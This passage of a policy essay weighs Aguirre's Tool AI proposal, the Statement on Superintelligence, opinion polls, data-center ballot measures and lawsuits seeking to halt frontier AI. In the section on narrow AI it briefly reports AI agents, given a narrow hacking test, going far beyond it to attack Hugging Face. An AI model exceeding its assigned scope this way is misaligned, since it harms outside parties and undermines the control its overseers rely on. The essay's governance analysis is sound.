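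The institute's concern about power applies even if AGI is not hype, because it expects power to become more concentrated if anyone builds AGI. Better models therefore make this concern more serious. Its objection to Schmidt also holds up well, because data centers use electricity now, whether or not AGI arrives. AI might help to invent cheaper clean energy, which would make a climate agreement easier to reach, but anyone who wants to justify data centers' emissions by a future solution should estimate when it will come and how much it will cut emissions.

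### Tools instead of AGI

Aguirre wants developers to build what he calls Tool AI instead of AGI. He divides AGI into three properties: autonomy, or how far a system acts without supervision; generality, or the range of things it can do; and intelligence, or how well it does them. He thinks people are so effective because they combine all three, and that AI with the same combination could replace them.

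Systems that lack some of these properties are much easier to control. AlphaGo beat the world's best players at the board game Go but could do nothing else. A program that bids in auctions acts by itself but has one simple job. A small language model can discuss almost anything, though not very well. Aguirre would allow systems that combine two of the properties, under strict controls, and ban those that combine all three at or above the level of top human experts.

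Governments would enforce this mainly by capping the computing power that developers may use to train and run their models. Developers of the most dangerous systems would be liable for any harm, even if they had taken care to avoid it. They could escape this strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive. Aguirre also wants any tool that acts by itself to come with a guarantee that includes a well-supported estimate of how likely it is to fail. Engineers already provide such estimates in other fields where failures can kill people.

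Aguirre expects tools to provide nearly everything people want from AGI. He argues that the world already has nuclear physicists and medical researchers, and that better tools would let them work much faster. AlphaFold needed only about one hundred-thousandth of the computing power that went into GPT-4. Tools might also be better for workers. Aguirre cites economic models by Anton Korinek and collaborators in which wages rise as AI takes over parts of people's jobs, but collapse once it can do too much of the work. Stopping short of AGI could allow higher productivity without that collapse.

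Aguirre admits that cures for disease would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He thinks the delay is worthwhile because almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits of AGI later, once it was safe, while a mistake made in haste might be permanent. But at 62 million deaths a year, more than a billion people would die during a 20-year wait. Tool AI would save some of them, and AGI could not have saved them all, but this is still the proposal's largest drawback.

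### Can AI stay narrow?

General-purpose models increasingly do work that once required specialized ones, which makes giving up general models look like a greater loss. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI showed that its general models could use reasoning and code to design new proteins, a task biologists usually leave to specialized models. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). Specialized models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so the general models had not fully replaced them.

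These results are a problem for anyone who wants only narrow AI, but Aguirre would accept a general and highly skilled system if people closely supervised it. Such supervision helped produce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since a mathematician guided the search. This suggests that at least some of the great discoveries people expect from AGI do not require AI to work alone.

Keeping such a system under supervision is harder. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that progress in one of the three properties tends to bring progress in the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous. The attack on Hugging Face supports this worry, since agents that OpenAI had given a narrow hacking test used their general skills to go far beyond it. Companies can also turn an assistant into an agent by connecting it to other software and letting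 it run. Rules would therefore have to cover how companies use their models as well as how they train them.

Some narrow tasks also require broad knowledge. A self-driving car, for example, has to understand almost anything that might happen on a road. Aguirre suggests a compromise in which a developer uses half of its computing budget to train a system generally and half to train it on a narrower range of tasks. The system might far outperform people in its own field and nearly match them elsewhere. It would be more useful than a purely narrow system, but also easier to turn into something like AGI.

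The proposal has become harder to carry out since Aguirre published it in March 2025, when he could describe full AGI as purely theoretical. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already highly autonomous, though they probably fell short of his definition because they were not as good as top experts at everything. A government that adopted his plan now might have to restrict models that companies already sell, and customers would resist that much more than a ban on something nobody had built.

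### Who may impose a risk on everyone?

Aguirre thinks humanity as a whole should decide whether to build AGI, and companies should not decide for everyone by racing. Like Häggström's demand for consent, his view rests on the common moral rule that people may take large risks with their own lives but not with other people's.

The rule cannot forbid every risk to others, or nobody could drive past a pedestrian. Most people accept driving because the danger from any one trip is tiny, pedestrians benefit from cars too, and elected governments write the rules of the road. The builders of AGI describe a much greater danger. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Amodei said in 2025 there was a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". People who do not want to take that chance cannot opt out, and no legislature has voted to accept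 it for them.

More than 71,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Agreement among scientists that superintelligence was safe would therefore not be enough to lift the ban. The statement does not cover AGI that merely matches skilled people.

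The institute published the statement in October 2025. Its signatories range from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, to Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The AI Safety Newsletter calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Their range is good evidence that the concern crosses political lines, but the number of signatures is weak evidence of what most people think, because people choose whether to sign.

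One objection is that societies have never put earlier technologies to a vote. A reader commenting on the blogger thezvi's post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* asks whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, ever met the statement's two conditions. The objection has some force, because useful inventions often frighten people at first, and requiring strong public support might have delayed vaccination. But the printing press could not kill everyone, and societies could correct their mistakes as they went along. Medicines and aircraft are closer comparisons, and companies cannot sell either without a regulator's approval. These precedents support requiring AGI developers to get permission from a public body, which is less than a worldwide vote but more than they need today.

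Dean Ball, a critic of the statement, objects that only a global organization with nearly unchecked power could enforce the ban, and that such an organization might be worse than the danger. He also asks how researchers could show that superintelligence was safe if they were not allowed to work on it. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labor before they had defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that child labor is much easier to restrict. He is right, but governments could count chips and inspect large data centers without a world government. His objection is stronger against a ban that must last decades, because better algorithms would let smaller and smaller projects break it.

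Ball is right to ask about proof, and thezvi, who signed the statement, agrees that nobody can prove superintelligence safe. The realistic aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as people do with most other dangers. But somebody has to decide what level is acceptable, and because that depends on values, experts cannot decide it for everyone else.

Delay also harms people who never agreed to it, as the debate over Bostrom's models showed, so the need for consent cannot by itself decide between pursuing AGI and delaying it. It is a better argument about how the decision should be made. Whoever decides, either way, should answer to the people the decision harms, but chief executives answer mainly to their shareholders.

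### What polls and ballots measure

The Associated Press and the research center NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults between September 24 and 28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. Another 27% of adults said the pace was "about right" (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

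The poll also covered priorities for the government. About eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. This is evidence that most Americans do not want their government to put the race first. But participants rated each priority separately, so they did not have to say how much competitiveness they would give up for more control.

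The question about speed did not mention AGI, and people may have had many reasons for their answers. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Someone with that worry might want slower automation but not object to an AI system that cures cancer.

The Future of Life Institute asked more directly about superhuman AI in its own poll. Greg Colbourn, a forum user, quotes the results in a comment on plex's post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025): 64% thought nobody should develop it until it was proven safe, and 5% supported the status quo of "fast, unregulated development". The two 64% figures match by coincidence, since the questions were different. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, and its wording probably favored its position. Few people would choose "unregulated" development of anything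 dangerous, and people easily agree that a technology should be safe first when they aren't told what they might lose by waiting. It would be fairer to tell them that superhuman AI might cure major diseases and might also kill everyone, then ask how long they would be willing to wait.

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers. They sided against the data centers in nearly every case, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Unlike people who answer a poll, these voters were giving up possible jobs and tax revenue.

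But the people who rejected data centers were voting on buildings near their homes. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Many might also have voted against a chemical plant, and some may use AI every day. The measures also came from places where people already cared enough to demand a vote, so the results cannot be taken to represent the whole country. The votes show that people will reject the local burdens of AI when they have the chance, but they are not evidence of what people think of AGI.

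### Asking a court to stop AGI

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The four nonprofits asked the California court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models, which Congress has not done. They object in their complaint that no other industry may treat "its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable.

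The nonprofits rely on a California law against unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five practices as unlawful: developing AGI or superintelligence, recursive self-improvement, and releasing systems that could cause a catastrophe, hack other people's computers or escape their developers' control. The complaint also calls the companies' conduct a public nuisance, a harm to the health or comfort of the public. To show that they were harmed themselves, the nonprofits say they had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the dangers of AI.

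The claim against AGI itself will probably be the hardest to win. AI agents have already attacked companies and government websites, so a court can examine what happened and who was harmed. The harm from AGI is still a prediction, even if the companies' own leaders have made it. A judge could order better safeguards against hacking without deciding whether AGI is a legitimate goal. No court had ruled on the case by the day after the nonprofits filed it.

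People who want faster progress have gone to court too. In September, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division over what they call an illegal agreement to slow down. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they want to represent all subscribers in the country and argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own for safety. Their lawyer said that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between the most powerful companies controlled its safety. The users and the nonprofits want opposite things from the companies, but both object to letting the companies decide the matter themselves.

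A court has more right to decide than a company, because it applies laws that elected representatives wrote and must give reasons that a higher court can review. But a judge in San Francisco can examine only the parties and evidence in one case, and an order against five American companies would not bind DeepSeek. After Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, OpenAI said it wanted policies that covered the whole industry and "not just one company". Congress could write such rules, and Swenson reports that the Democrats who won control of it in November stress the need for regulation. But Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even Congress would be deciding for billions of people who cannot vote for it.
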